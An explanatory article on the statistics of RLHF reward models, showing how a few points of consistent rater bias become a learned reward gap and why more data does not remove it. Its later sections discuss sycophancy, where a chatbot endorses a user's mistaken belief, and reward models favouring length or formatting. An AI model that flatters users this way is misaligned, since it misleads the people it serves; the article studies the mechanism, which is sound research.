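# How a small consistent shift in pairwise preference becomes a large learned reward gap

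## How does a reward model learn from choices between two responses?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. Developers show a rater two responses to the same prompt and record which one the rater chooses. The rater is usually a person but can be another language model. Developers use many of these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each response a single score. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Raters do not judge on quality alone. If they slightly but consistently prefer longer answers, for example, the reward model learns that preference in the same way it learns their other preferences, and its scores reflect it.

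### What developers record

Asking people to choose between two responses avoids the need for them to grade on the same scale. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. They chose votes because a large crowd of users would not apply a grading rubric in the same way. Two visitors might give the same answer a seven and a five out of ten, but both can still pick the better of two answers. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expect human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to act on but hard to write down as rules.

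At the AI company Anthropic, a crowdworker typed a message to the model, saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. The worker could also mark how strong the preference was. The researchers discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference and ignored strength in the rest, counting each as one win for one reply, with no ties. Each record therefore contains only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, so a strong preference looks the same as a fairly weak one. Strength of preference can be inferred in training only from how often raters pick one kind of response over another.

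*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the usual way to train a model from such records. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, 36 of them for nine responses. To make the reward model, they removed the final layer of a language model and trained the rest on these pairs to output one number, the score. They then trained the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model (the reference policy). A later method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the loss for this method from the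 same model of choice, so the same arithmetic applies.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The prevalent one, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of responses A and B. The probability that a rater picks A is then

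P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 1/2, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Solving for the scores, with p for the choice probability, gives the inverse:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The left-hand side is the reward gap, and the right-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A. Suppose raters choose A over B 70% of the time. The odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the natural logarithm of that is 0.85, so a reward model that fits these raters exactly gives A a reward 0.85 higher than B's.

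The Elo system used in chess also converts a rating difference into a win probability with a logistic curve, but it uses powers of 10 and divides the difference by 400. One unit of log-odds is therefore 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. Bai and colleagues use this conversion to relate their reward model's scores to win rates among whole chatbots. Chatbot leaderboards report similar ratings. Chiang and colleagues first published Elo scores and later switched to Bradley-Terry coefficients, which they consider better for statistical estimation.

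| Raters choose A | Odds | Reward gap (log-odds) | Elo points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 0.41 | 70 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 | 147 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 2.20 | 382 |
| 99% | 99.0 | 4.60 | 798 |

The inverse formula works on one pair at a time, but a single set of scores has to fit every pair, and sometimes no set can. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C. Raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. Each preference implies a score gap of ln 2, about 0.69, but gaps around a loop must sum to zero and these sum to 2.08. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Loops like this can arise when developers pool the choices of people who disagree, even if each person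 is consistent. A preference for a feature that is simply present or absent does not cause this problem on its own, because two groups of responses cannot form a loop.

### Fitting scores to choices

Training searches for scores that make the recorded choices probable. The loss on one record is

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

and developers minimize its average over the dataset. Take a hundred comparisons between the same two responses, of which A wins 70. With equal scores the prediction is 50% and the average loss is 0.69. Each win for A pulls the gap up and each win for B pulls it down, with a force equal to the probability that the model had given to the other outcome. At the start every pull has a force of 0.5, and A's 70 outweigh B's 30. As the gap widens, A's wins become less surprising and B's more so, until at 0.85 the two sides balance (70 × 0.3 = 30 × 0.7). The average loss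 there is 0.61. A gap of 3 would fit A's wins better still, but B's 30 wins would then cost so much that the average would rise to 0.95. Training on repeated comparisons does not, in other words, push the majority's choice as high as it will go. It stops, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) also explains, when the predicted win probabilities match the win rates in the data.

Reward modeling data rarely includes a hundred votes on one pair, because a given response usually appears in a single comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons and each model appeared in over 26,000 on average. One comparison is too little to estimate a separate score for each response, so the reward model has to predict scores from properties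 that many responses share.

In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, r = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + …, where a feature is a property that can differ within a pair, such as length, formatting or agreement with the user. The reward gap is then the weighted sum of the feature differences, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes ordinary logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, with those differences as inputs. If f_1 is 1 for a response with a bulleted list and 0 for one without, w_1 is the amount that a list adds to the log-odds of being chosen, other features being equal. Training estimates w_1 using comparisons from thousands of unrelated prompts. Zhao describes the training of neural reward models in the same terms, as logistic regression on reward differences. The network computes its scores in a more complicated way, but the loss is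 identical.

Bai and colleagues tested whether a large network's scores fit the log-odds scale. They grouped pairs by the difference in score and checked how often the crowdworker had picked the higher-scoring response. The share followed the logistic curve very closely for a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, but the gaps were slightly too small for one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. So on pairs resembling the training data, a gap of 0.85 did mean that people chose the higher-scoring response about 70% of the time.

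### The zero and the unit of the scale

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward scale. Adding 5 to the scores of both responses to a prompt changes neither the difference between them nor the predicted choice. Zhao proves this for any constant that depends only on the prompt. A score of 2.1 therefore has no meaning by itself. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if raters only compare poems with poems and code with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a Python function's. Developers set the zero point by convention. The InstructGPT researchers shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0, and Chiang and colleagues assign one chatbot a coefficient of 0 and measure the others relative to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that comparisons can determine only the feature weights, or combinations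 of weights, that affect differences in reward. In a linear model, they can't determine the weight of a feature on which paired responses never differ.

The unit of reward comes from the randomness in raters' choices. Dong and colleagues start from the random-utility model, a standard account of choice in economics and psychology. Each response has a value to the rater, u_A or u_B. The rater perceives each value with a separate random error, ε_A or ε_B, and picks the response that then looks better. The errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and a scale τ sets its spread.

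The rater picks A when u_A + ε_A exceeds u_B + ε_B, which is to say when ε_B − ε_A is smaller than u_A − u_B. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, and so

P(A over B) = σ((u_A − u_B) / τ).

The step about the difference takes one integral. Set τ to 1 and write d for u_A − u_B. Given the error on A, the chance that B's error stays below ε_A + d is exp(−z e^(−d)), where z stands for e^(−ε_A). The variable z has density e^(−z) on the positive numbers, and averaging over it gives

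∫ e^(−z) exp(−z e^(−d)) dz = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d).

Comparing this with the Bradley-Terry formula shows that the learned reward r equals u/τ, up to the arbitrary constant. One unit of reward therefore corresponds to a difference in value of τ, the scale of the raters' errors. If A is worth one unit of value more than B, raters with τ = 0.5 choose A 88% of the time, raters with τ = 1 choose it 73% of the time, and raters with τ = 2 choose it 62% of the time. The fitted reward gaps are 2, 1 and 0.5 respectively, so the same two responses get a larger gap when the raters make smaller errors.

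Sun and colleagues derive the same formula by assuming that each annotator's verdict on a pair is fixed and that the randomness comes from which annotator receives the pair. Disagreement between people then has the same effect as error within one person. If the errors were Gaussian instead of Gumbel, the result would be Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. The two curves have nearly the same shape, and the choice between them is partly a matter of mathematical convenience.

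Agreement rates give a rough sense of how large one unit of reward is. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that its labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, two independent raters would agree that often when each picked the favored response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.6. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which gives a gap of about 1.1 by the same calculation. Real pairs vary a lot in difficulty, so these figures are only rough guides.

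### Rater bias and random label noise

The Bradley-Terry model allows for rater errors only if they have the same distribution for both responses. Random label noise comes close to meeting this condition. It consists of errors in the recorded choices that favor neither kind of response, such as when a rater misclicks or gets tired and stops reading. If one recorded choice in ten is reversed at random, a 70% preference appears in the data as 66% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and the fitted gap falls from 0.85 to 0.66. An even pair stays at 50%, so on average such noise shrinks existing gaps without creating new ones.

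Rater bias is a consistent effect on choices of a feature that the developer does not want rewarded for its own sake. Bai and colleagues ran into a plain case. They had told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, and yet the workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, which anyone could have discovered by clicking. In the random-utility model a bias of this kind adds an amount b to the perceived value of every response with the feature. When only A has it,

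P(A over B) = σ((u_A − u_B + b) / τ),

and the fitted gap is (u_A − u_B + b)/τ. Two responses of equal value now sit b/τ apart. Nothing in the choices themselves separates b from real value, since raters who overvalue links by b leave the same records as raters to whom links are truly worth b. What counts as bias depends on the developer's purpose. Zhao gives the example of annotators who prefer detailed answers because the terse ones omit important qualifications. Their judgment is sound, and it becomes a problem only when the reward model credits the length and not the qualifications.

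Three quantities with different units are easy to confuse here. The preference shift is the change in choice probability that a bias causes, in percentage points. If raters pick the response with a link 53% of the time, where quality alone would give 50%, the shift is three points. The reward gap is the corresponding difference in score, here about 0.12 in log-odds. The change in what the policy writes is the difference in how often the trained model produces links. This also depends on how strongly the developer optimizes and how common links were in the reference policy's output, so a three-point shift among raters does not mean three points more links. A reward model could score the linked response higher in every otherwise equal pair by only 0.12 each time, so winning nearly every comparison does not imply a large reward gap.

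## How large a reward gap does a shift of a few points produce?

As the web link example showed, if a bias raises the share of raters who pick response A over an equally good response B from 50% to 53%, the reward gap is only 0.12. The same three-point shift produces a larger gap when raters already agree about a pair. An average shift of three points across a dataset can also come from a much larger shift on some of its pairs.

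### One pair at a time

For a single pair, the calculation is a subtraction. If raters choose A with probability p₀ without the bias and p₁ with it, the bias changes the reward gap by

Δr = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)).

The table applies this to a three-point shift from five starting points.

| Without the bias | With the bias | Odds multiplied by | Change in reward gap | Elo points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
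| 50% | 53% | 1.13 | 0.12 | 21 |
| 70% | 73% | 1.16 | 0.15 | 26 |
| 80% | 83% | 1.22 | 0.20 | 35 |
| 90% | 93% | 1.48 | 0.39 | 68 |
| 96% | 99% | 4.13 | 1.42 | 246 |

The pattern follows from the slope of the log-odds curve, ln(p/(1 − p)). The slope is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at 50%, 11 at 90%, 26 at 96% and 101 at 99%. Near 50%, each percentage point therefore adds about 0.04 to the reward gap, so a five-point shift adds about 0.20. Multiplying the shift by the starting slope gives a good estimate there, but it underestimates the gap near 100% because the slope keeps rising during the shift. For the last row, this estimate is 0.78, a little over half the true figure.

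Raising A's win rate from 50% to 53% cuts B's wins from 50 in a hundred to 47, a reduction of 6%. Raising it from 96% to 99% cuts B's wins from 4 in a hundred to 1, and that fourfold reduction accounts for 1.39 of the 1.42 change in the reward gap. For the same reason, a shift toward 50% changes the gap less than an equal shift toward 0% or 100%. If the feature belongs to the response that raters usually reject and raises its win rate from 4% to 7%, the gap changes by 0.59.

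The rows of the table describe different biases, not one bias acting on different pairs. A bias that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds shifts the choice probability by different amounts in different pairs. Adding 0.12 to the log-odds moves an even pair from 50% to 53%, but a 90% pair only to 91.0% and a 96% pair to 96.4%. Moving the 96% pair by three points would take a bias about twelve times as large.

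A bias of 0.12 is at most about a tenth of the typical gap between two responses, which the agreement rates among raters at OpenAI and Anthropic suggested is roughly 1.1 to 1.6. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) compares chatbots by Elo score and equates a lead of 100 points with a 64% win rate. On that scale, the bias is 21 points. The bias reverses the order of two responses only when the response it disfavors would otherwise lead by less than 0.12. Such near-ties are probably more common among good responses. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices less accurately when both responses had high scores, and one of their explanations is that the scores of such pairs are close together.

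All these figures assume that the trained scores match the choice probabilities exactly. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), the best fit does match them if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the class of functions that training searches contains the reward behind those choices. A network trained on many thousands of different pairs will be slightly off on some of them.

### A shift in some of the labels

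A bias need not affect every recorded choice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters who work under sustained strain, for example because they read distressing material day after day. They hypothesize that such raters come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. Let f be the fraction of labels that raters produce in this state, and δ the amount by which the state shifts their choice probability. The reward model is trained on the mixture, in which the probability of choosing the validating response is

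(1 − f) p₀ + f (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ.

If a fifth of the labels shift by 15 points, the aggregate shifts by three, and an evenly split pair gets a gap of 0.12. If a tenth of the labels shift by 10 points, the aggregate shifts by one and the gap is 0.04. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values to illustrate the formula. Nobody has measured the fraction of labels that shift (f) or the size of the shift (δ) for strained raters, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, which is a different job from ranking chatbot responses. In their algebra, dilution shrinks a consistent shift without removing it, but this is no evidence that the shift exists or is as large as three points. They describe the resulting gap as small for a single pair and think it matters because it could recur across a whole class of prompts.

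Different groups of raters can produce the same 53% preference for A. Everyone might lean toward A by three points, a fifth of the raters might lean by 15 points, or six raters in a hundred might always choose A while the other 94 are indifferent. The fitted gap is 0.12 in each case, even though fitting only the six who always choose A would push the gap up without limit. The reward model isn't given the rater's identity or state, so training averages the probabilities across raters before converting them to log-odds.

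*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It includes the rater's identity and, when developers merge datasets collected for different purposes, the instructions the rater was following. The paper proves that, if data is unlimited and every pair is equally likely to be compared, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the others. The Borda count depends on how often people favor a response, not on how much it matters to them.

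Their example is a college admissions chatbot that learns from its customers' choices. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If customers choose the alternative over a response about the grant 80% of the time, the reward model scores the grant response ln 4, or about 1.39, below the alternative. The gap is the same whether the grant is a minor convenience to the customers who chose that response or determines whether they can afford college.

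### A shift on some of the prompts

The reward model takes the prompt as input, but not the rater's state. Suppose a bias shifts choices by 30 points on a tenth of the prompts and has no effect on the rest. The average shift over the dataset is again three points. If the pairs are otherwise even, raters choose the favored response 80% of the time on the affected prompts. A reward model that recognizes those prompts learns a gap of 1.39 there, or 241 Elo points, and a gap of zero elsewhere. If the same 30-point shift instead affected a random tenth of the labels on every prompt, every gap would be 0.12. A reward model that recognizes the affected prompts imperfectly learns gaps between these two results.

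Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let δ vary with the prompt. They expect strained raters' preference for validation to be concentrated in conversations about distress, loneliness or loss, and to be near zero for neutral questions. If they are right, a single figure for the whole dataset would greatly understate the bias in those emotional conversations, where it matters most.

### Why decided pairs hide part of the effect

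An average preference shift can understate a bias even when the bias is equally strong on every prompt. In most pairs one response is better, and raters who can see that will choose it whether or not the other has an attractive feature.

Suppose A always has the feature, and quality favors A by 2 units of log-odds in half the pairs and B by 2 in the other half. Without any bias, raters choose A 88.1% of the time in the first half and 11.9% in the second, which averages to 50%. If the feature adds w to the log-odds of choosing A in every pair, we need to find the w that raises the average to 53%.

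A small w changes a choice probability by about w × p(1 − p). Here p(1 − p) is 0.105 in both halves, compared with 0.25 for an even pair, so w has to be about 0.03/0.105, or 0.29. The exact solution is 0.284, at which raters choose A 90.8% of the time when it is better and 15.2% of the time when it is worse. The same effect would move an even pair from 50% to 57%. It is more than twice the 0.12 that the three-point average shift seems to imply, and it would have to be 0.63 if quality favored one response by 3 units instead of 2. In general, w is roughly the average shift divided by the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs. Because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, a uniform effect that moves the average from 50% to 53% must be at least 0.12.

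The weight a reward model learns for the feature depends on whether the model can detect the difference in quality. If it can, it has to predict 90.8% for half of the pairs and 15.2% for the other half, which requires a feature weight of 0.284. A model that could detect only the feature would predict 53% for every pair and learn a weight of 0.12. Real reward models detect some differences in quality and miss others, so for a uniform bias they should learn a weight between 0.12 and 0.284.

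Statisticians call this property of the odds noncollapsibility, and *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) describes it as well established. Medical researchers encounter it when they compare treated and untreated groups. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives an example in which treatment multiplies every patient's odds of the outcome by 10, but a background variable makes some patients almost certain to have the outcome and others almost certain not to. In the pooled groups, treatment multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. On the log-odds scale, an effect of 2.30 appears as 0.47, even though the randomization is sound and more data would not change the result.

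*Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* (Schuster, Twisk and colleagues, 2021) attributes the discrepancy to the scale of logistic regression coefficients. Logistic regression fixes the unexplained variance at 3.29, the variance of a logistic distribution. When researchers add a variable that helps predict the outcome, the other coefficients grow to fit the new scale, even if that variable is unrelated to the treatment. The same thing happens with rewards, because quality differences that the reward model cannot detect shrink the gaps just as larger rater errors would. In the paper's simulations, the discrepancy vanished when the treatment had no effect, so averaging over decided pairs can hide the size of a bias but can't create one.

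If raters pick the response with a certain feature 53% of the time, and the feature is unrelated to quality, then a uniform bias toward that feature is worth at least 0.12 in reward. If the feature tends to occur in better responses, the raw win rate reflects both bias and quality, so 0.12 may be too high or too low an estimate of the bias.

### Which average sets the mean reward gap

Biases can also vary from one response to the next, so it is useful to have a rule for the gap between two whole groups of responses. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive one for sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to endorse a user's mistaken belief. For a prompt that expresses such a belief, they divide the possible responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. A pair with one response of each kind is a mixed pair. They then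 define a bias statistic,

B = the average over mixed pairs of ln(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response, and where each group's responses occur as often as the reference policy writes them.

Their Theorem 4 concerns preferences that some set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce exactly. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the mean reward of agreeing responses exceeds that of correcting responses if and only if B is positive. The proof establishes something stronger, namely that the mean reward gap equals B. If the true choice probability for a pair is p and the model predicts q, the expected loss is

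−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) = h(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

The term h(p) measures how unpredictable the raters are, which no choice of scores can change. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction q is from the true probability p, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Some set of scores makes it zero for every pair, so the best fit must too. The difference between the two scores in each mixed pair then equals the log-odds, and averaging over the pairs gives the result.

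For example, the pairs with quality gaps of 2 units have log-odds of 2.284 and −1.716 with the bias, which average to 0.284. Averaging the choice probabilities first gives 53%, and converting that to log-odds gives a misleadingly low 0.12.

The two calculations can give opposite answers about which group scores higher. Suppose that 95% of the mixed pairs have a choice probability of 0.55 in favor of agreement, and the other 5%, in which the agreeing response endorses something dangerous, have one of 0.01. The average choice probability is 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.01, or 52.3%, so raters seem to lean toward agreement. The average log-odds are 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × (−4.60), or −0.04, so the reward model scores agreeing responses slightly lower on average. A small change can reverse the sign, since the average log-odds would be +0.02 if the dangerous responses won 3% of their comparisons instead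 of 1%.

Rare pairs can also raise the mean gap. If raters split evenly on 94% of mixed pairs and choose the agreeing response 99% of the time on the remaining 6%, they choose it 52.9% of the time on average, and the mean gap is 0.28. When six raters in a hundred always chose A, the gap was only 0.12 because the reward model could not distinguish their choices from those of the other raters. It can distinguish between responses, so the large gaps on a few lopsided pairs count fully in the mean.

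Shapira and colleagues prove that however strongly raters favor agreement on average, the mean reward gap can still favor the opposite. For large majorities, this is little more than a mathematical possibility. With an average win rate of 90%, their construction needs rare agreeing responses that would win less than once in a billion billion comparisons. An average near 50% requires much less extreme responses, and the example with 52.3% needed nothing more extreme than a 1% win rate. The caution therefore applies mostly to shifts of a few points.

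B reflects any real difference in quality between the two groups as well as systematic bias in annotators' preferences, though they interpret it as a measure of the bias. If raters would choose a correction over agreement 70% of the time without the bias, B starts at −0.85. A bias of 0.12 raises it only to −0.73, so corrections still score higher. A bias of this size makes agreement the higher-scoring option only on prompts where corrections would otherwise lead by less than 0.12.

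Theorem 4 fails when no set of scores can reproduce the preferences. Shapira and colleagues give an example with two agreeing responses, a and b, and two corrections, c and d. Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% and c to b 64%, so the preferences form a cycle. The lopsided comparison of b with d makes B positive, at 0.32. But the scores that best fit all the pairs together are on average 0.07 lower for the agreeing responses than for the corrections.

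Their Theorem 5 limits how far such a compromise can depart from B. Let ε be the average error in the model's predicted choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and predicted probabilities lie between c and 1 − c. Then

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε / (c(1 − c)).

The factor 1/(c(1 − c)) is the slope of the log-odds curve at its steepest point in that range. Multiplying an error in probability by this factor gives the largest error in reward it could cause. With probabilities between 30% and 70%, an average error of one percentage point reduces the mean gap by at most 0.05, so a B of 0.12 guarantees a mean gap of at least 0.07. With probabilities between 5% and 95%, the same error could reduce it by as much as 0.21, so a B of 0.12 does not guarantee a positive mean gap.

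## Why does collecting more comparisons not average the shift away?

More comparisons make the estimate of a reward gap more precise, but they don't move it toward the gap that unbiased raters would have produced. If raters choose A over an equally good B 53% of the time, the estimated gap approaches 0.12 rather than 0 as the dataset grows.

### Size and certainty

Suppose n independent raters compare A and B, each choosing A with probability p. The share who choose A varies by luck from one set of raters to another, with a standard error (its typical distance from p) of √(p(1 − p)/n). Multiplying by the slope of the log-odds curve, 1/(p(1 − p)), gives the standard error of the reward gap:

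SE = 1 / √(n p(1 − p)).

Near 50%, p(1 − p) is about 1/4 and the standard error is about 2/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

| Comparisons | Standard error of the gap | Gap of 0.12 in standard errors | Range of 95% of estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.6 | −0.27 to 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 1.9 | 0.00 to 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 6.0 | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.0063 | 19 | 0.11 to 0.13 |

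With 100 comparisons, B wins the majority by luck about a quarter of the time. With 1,000, this happens about 3% of the time, and with 10,000, practically never. As the dataset grows, the gap is more standard errors from zero, but its size stays at 0.12.

Since A and B are equally good, the correct gap is zero. With n comparisons, the typical error of the estimate is √(0.12² + 4/n), which combines the bias with the sampling error. It is 0.23 with 100 comparisons, 0.14 with 1,000 and 0.12 with 10,000, and it never falls below 0.12. Beyond about 280 comparisons, the bias contributes more to the error than sampling error does.

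Sun and colleagues prove that neural reward models converge in a similar way. If the true reward is smooth enough and training gets close enough to the best fit, the expected discrepancy between predicted and true choice probabilities approaches zero as comparisons accumulate. The true probabilities describe how annotators actually choose, so if the annotators are biased, the model converges on biased predictions.

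### Random errors shrink the bias and the quality signal together

Random label noise, by contrast, shrinks existing gaps without creating new ones, as the example of one reversed choice in ten showed. If random errors flip a share ε of the recorded choices, the data show A as the winner with probability

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2). As long as ε is below one half, every preference moves closer to 50% and none changes direction. More data removes the scatter that the flips cause, but not the shrinkage.

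*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real annotation noise at 5% to 20% of labels, while *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) says that over 20% of labels in preference datasets may be noisy. The table shows how these noise rates affect a three-point bias and a quality difference that 70% of raters recognize.

| Labels flipped | Gap from the bias | Gap from quality | Bias as a share of quality |
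| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.120 | 0.85 | 14% |
| 10% | 0.096 | 0.66 | 14% |
| 20% | 0.072 | 0.49 | 15% |
| 30% | 0.048 | 0.32 | 15% |

The flips reduce the two gaps almost in proportion. At a 20% flip rate, it also takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons for each gap to be the same number of standard errors from zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training loss that subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels and divides by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate. With the right value of ε, this correction restores the quality gap to 0.85, but it also restores the bias to 0.12, because the bias was already in the choices before anyone recorded them wrongly.

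In experiments, random label flips weaken preferences without reversing them. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), Shen, Sharma and Qin flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets. Their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, while the predicted probabilities moved closer to 50%. The models kept most of their accuracy because it depends only on which response scores higher, not on the margin. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making half the labels random, equivalent to flipping a quarter of them, lowered accuracy on a standard benchmark from 84% to 76%.

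In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) directly measured the margins between chosen and rejected responses, using 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Its average margin halved at a flip rate of 16%, and a larger model's halved at 33%. With an exact fit, small gaps would halve at 25% and larger gaps sooner, so the larger model kept more of its margin than the formula predicts. At a flip rate of 50%, the small model's confident correct predictions had almost disappeared, but its confident wrong ones had not become more common.

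Extra data does help with random label errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with 300,000 simulated comparisons, in which random choice made about a third of the labels differ from their noiseless versions. The relationship between data and performance kept the same form, with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise.

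Careless rating can also leave the size of the bias relative to quality unchanged. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) considers two models of an uncommitted rater. In the first, the rater sometimes labels at random, which has the same effect as flipping some labels. In the second, the rater makes larger errors on every pair, which shrinks the reward gaps from bias and from quality by the same factor.

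The balance between quality and bias does change if raters get worse at judging quality while their bias stays the same. Someone who skims two long proofs may miss an error but can still see which proof is longer. Suppose the better response leads by 0.85 on quality and the bias favors the worse one. Careful raters choose the better response 67% of the time. If they respond to only half of the quality difference, the bias doubles relative to quality and the share falls to 58%. If they respond to only a tenth, the worse response wins 51% of the time, a reversal that random flips could not produce.

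### Pooling across prompts

Most pairs get only one label or a few, so the evidence for a small bias has to come from many pairs. Measuring a gap of 0.12 on one pair with a standard error half that size would take about 1,100 raters. A wins 53% of the time with the bias and 50% without it, so a single label gives almost no evidence of the bias, and no individual record looks wrong.

The reward model can still learn the bias precisely if the feature recurs. If 20,000 prompts have one comparison each, and exactly one response has a bulleted list in half of the pairs, logistic regression uses all 10,000 of those pairs to estimate the weight on lists. If the pairs are otherwise close to even, the standard error is 0.02, the same as if 10,000 raters had judged one pair. The general formula is about 2/√(ns), where s is the share of the n pairs in which only one response has the feature, provided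 that the feature is unrelated to the others. Even if a feature differs in only 1% of 100,000 pairs, the model estimates its weight from 1,000 comparisons.

Much of what makes an answer right is specific to its prompt. Whether a response gives the correct date for a treaty may matter in one comparison out of 100,000, and that label is little help in judging the dates of other treaties. To score such facts correctly, the reward model has to rely on what the underlying language model had already learned, or on signs of accuracy that recur across prompts. Pooling comparisons gives recurring features an advantage over prompt-specific ones, whether or not the developer wants them. It also helps the model learn desirable recurring features, such as answering the user's question.

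Several studies suggest that reward models learn surface features easily. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, confidence markers and template-like phrases among the cues that reward models use as shortcuts. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), training loss quickly fell to zero when a reward model was trained only on the strongest preferences, which the paper attributes to the model learning surface patterns.

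*A Long Way to Go* (2023) examines three datasets in which raters preferred the longer response in 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs. It tracks the reward model's margin on each training pair over several passes through the data. Most margins stayed near zero, but the large ones tended to favor the longer response, as did most of the confident mistakes. The analysis leaves out the first pass, so it shows that length is easy to learn but not that models learn it first. Models also don't have to rely on length. Balancing a dataset of Stack Exchange answers by length reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.55 to −0.09, and the model still predicted 62% of preferences correctly, down from 70%.

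Wu's experiment suggests that random label noise can increase the relative importance of length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. An exact fit would have shrunk all the preferences roughly in proportion, so the network must have lost other information faster than it lost length. This is plausibly because length differs in nearly every pair, so thousands of noisy labels together still measure its effect well, while there was little evidence for rarer features even before the labels were flipped.

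*PaTaRM* (2025) suggests the opposite effect, that mild label noise disrupts superficial patterns a model would otherwise settle on too early. This is a conjecture from benchmark scores, based on the paper's own reward-modeling method reaching a higher peak score with 10–20% of the labels flipped than with none. Wu measured the correlation with length directly and used ordinary Bradley-Terry training, so his result is the better guide here.

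### Raters who lean together

The standard errors so far assume that raters choose independently. Raters who work for the same vendor, under the same instructions and on the same schedule, may lean the same way. Let ρ be the correlation between the choices of two raters in the same cluster of m people. The variance of the cluster's total contains m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large as a variance. The variance of its average is therefore larger than under independence by a factor of

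design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Survey statisticians attribute this formula for the design effect to Leslie Kish. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply it to 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with one label per rater and a within-cluster correlation of ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. The standard error of the gap rises from 0.063 to 0.29, and a gap of 0.12 falls from 1.9 standard errors to 0.4.

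The expected shift is still three points. Correlation makes the bias harder for a developer to detect, but the reward model trains on it anyway. Nobody has directly measured ρ for RLHF raters, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose 0.1 as an illustration.

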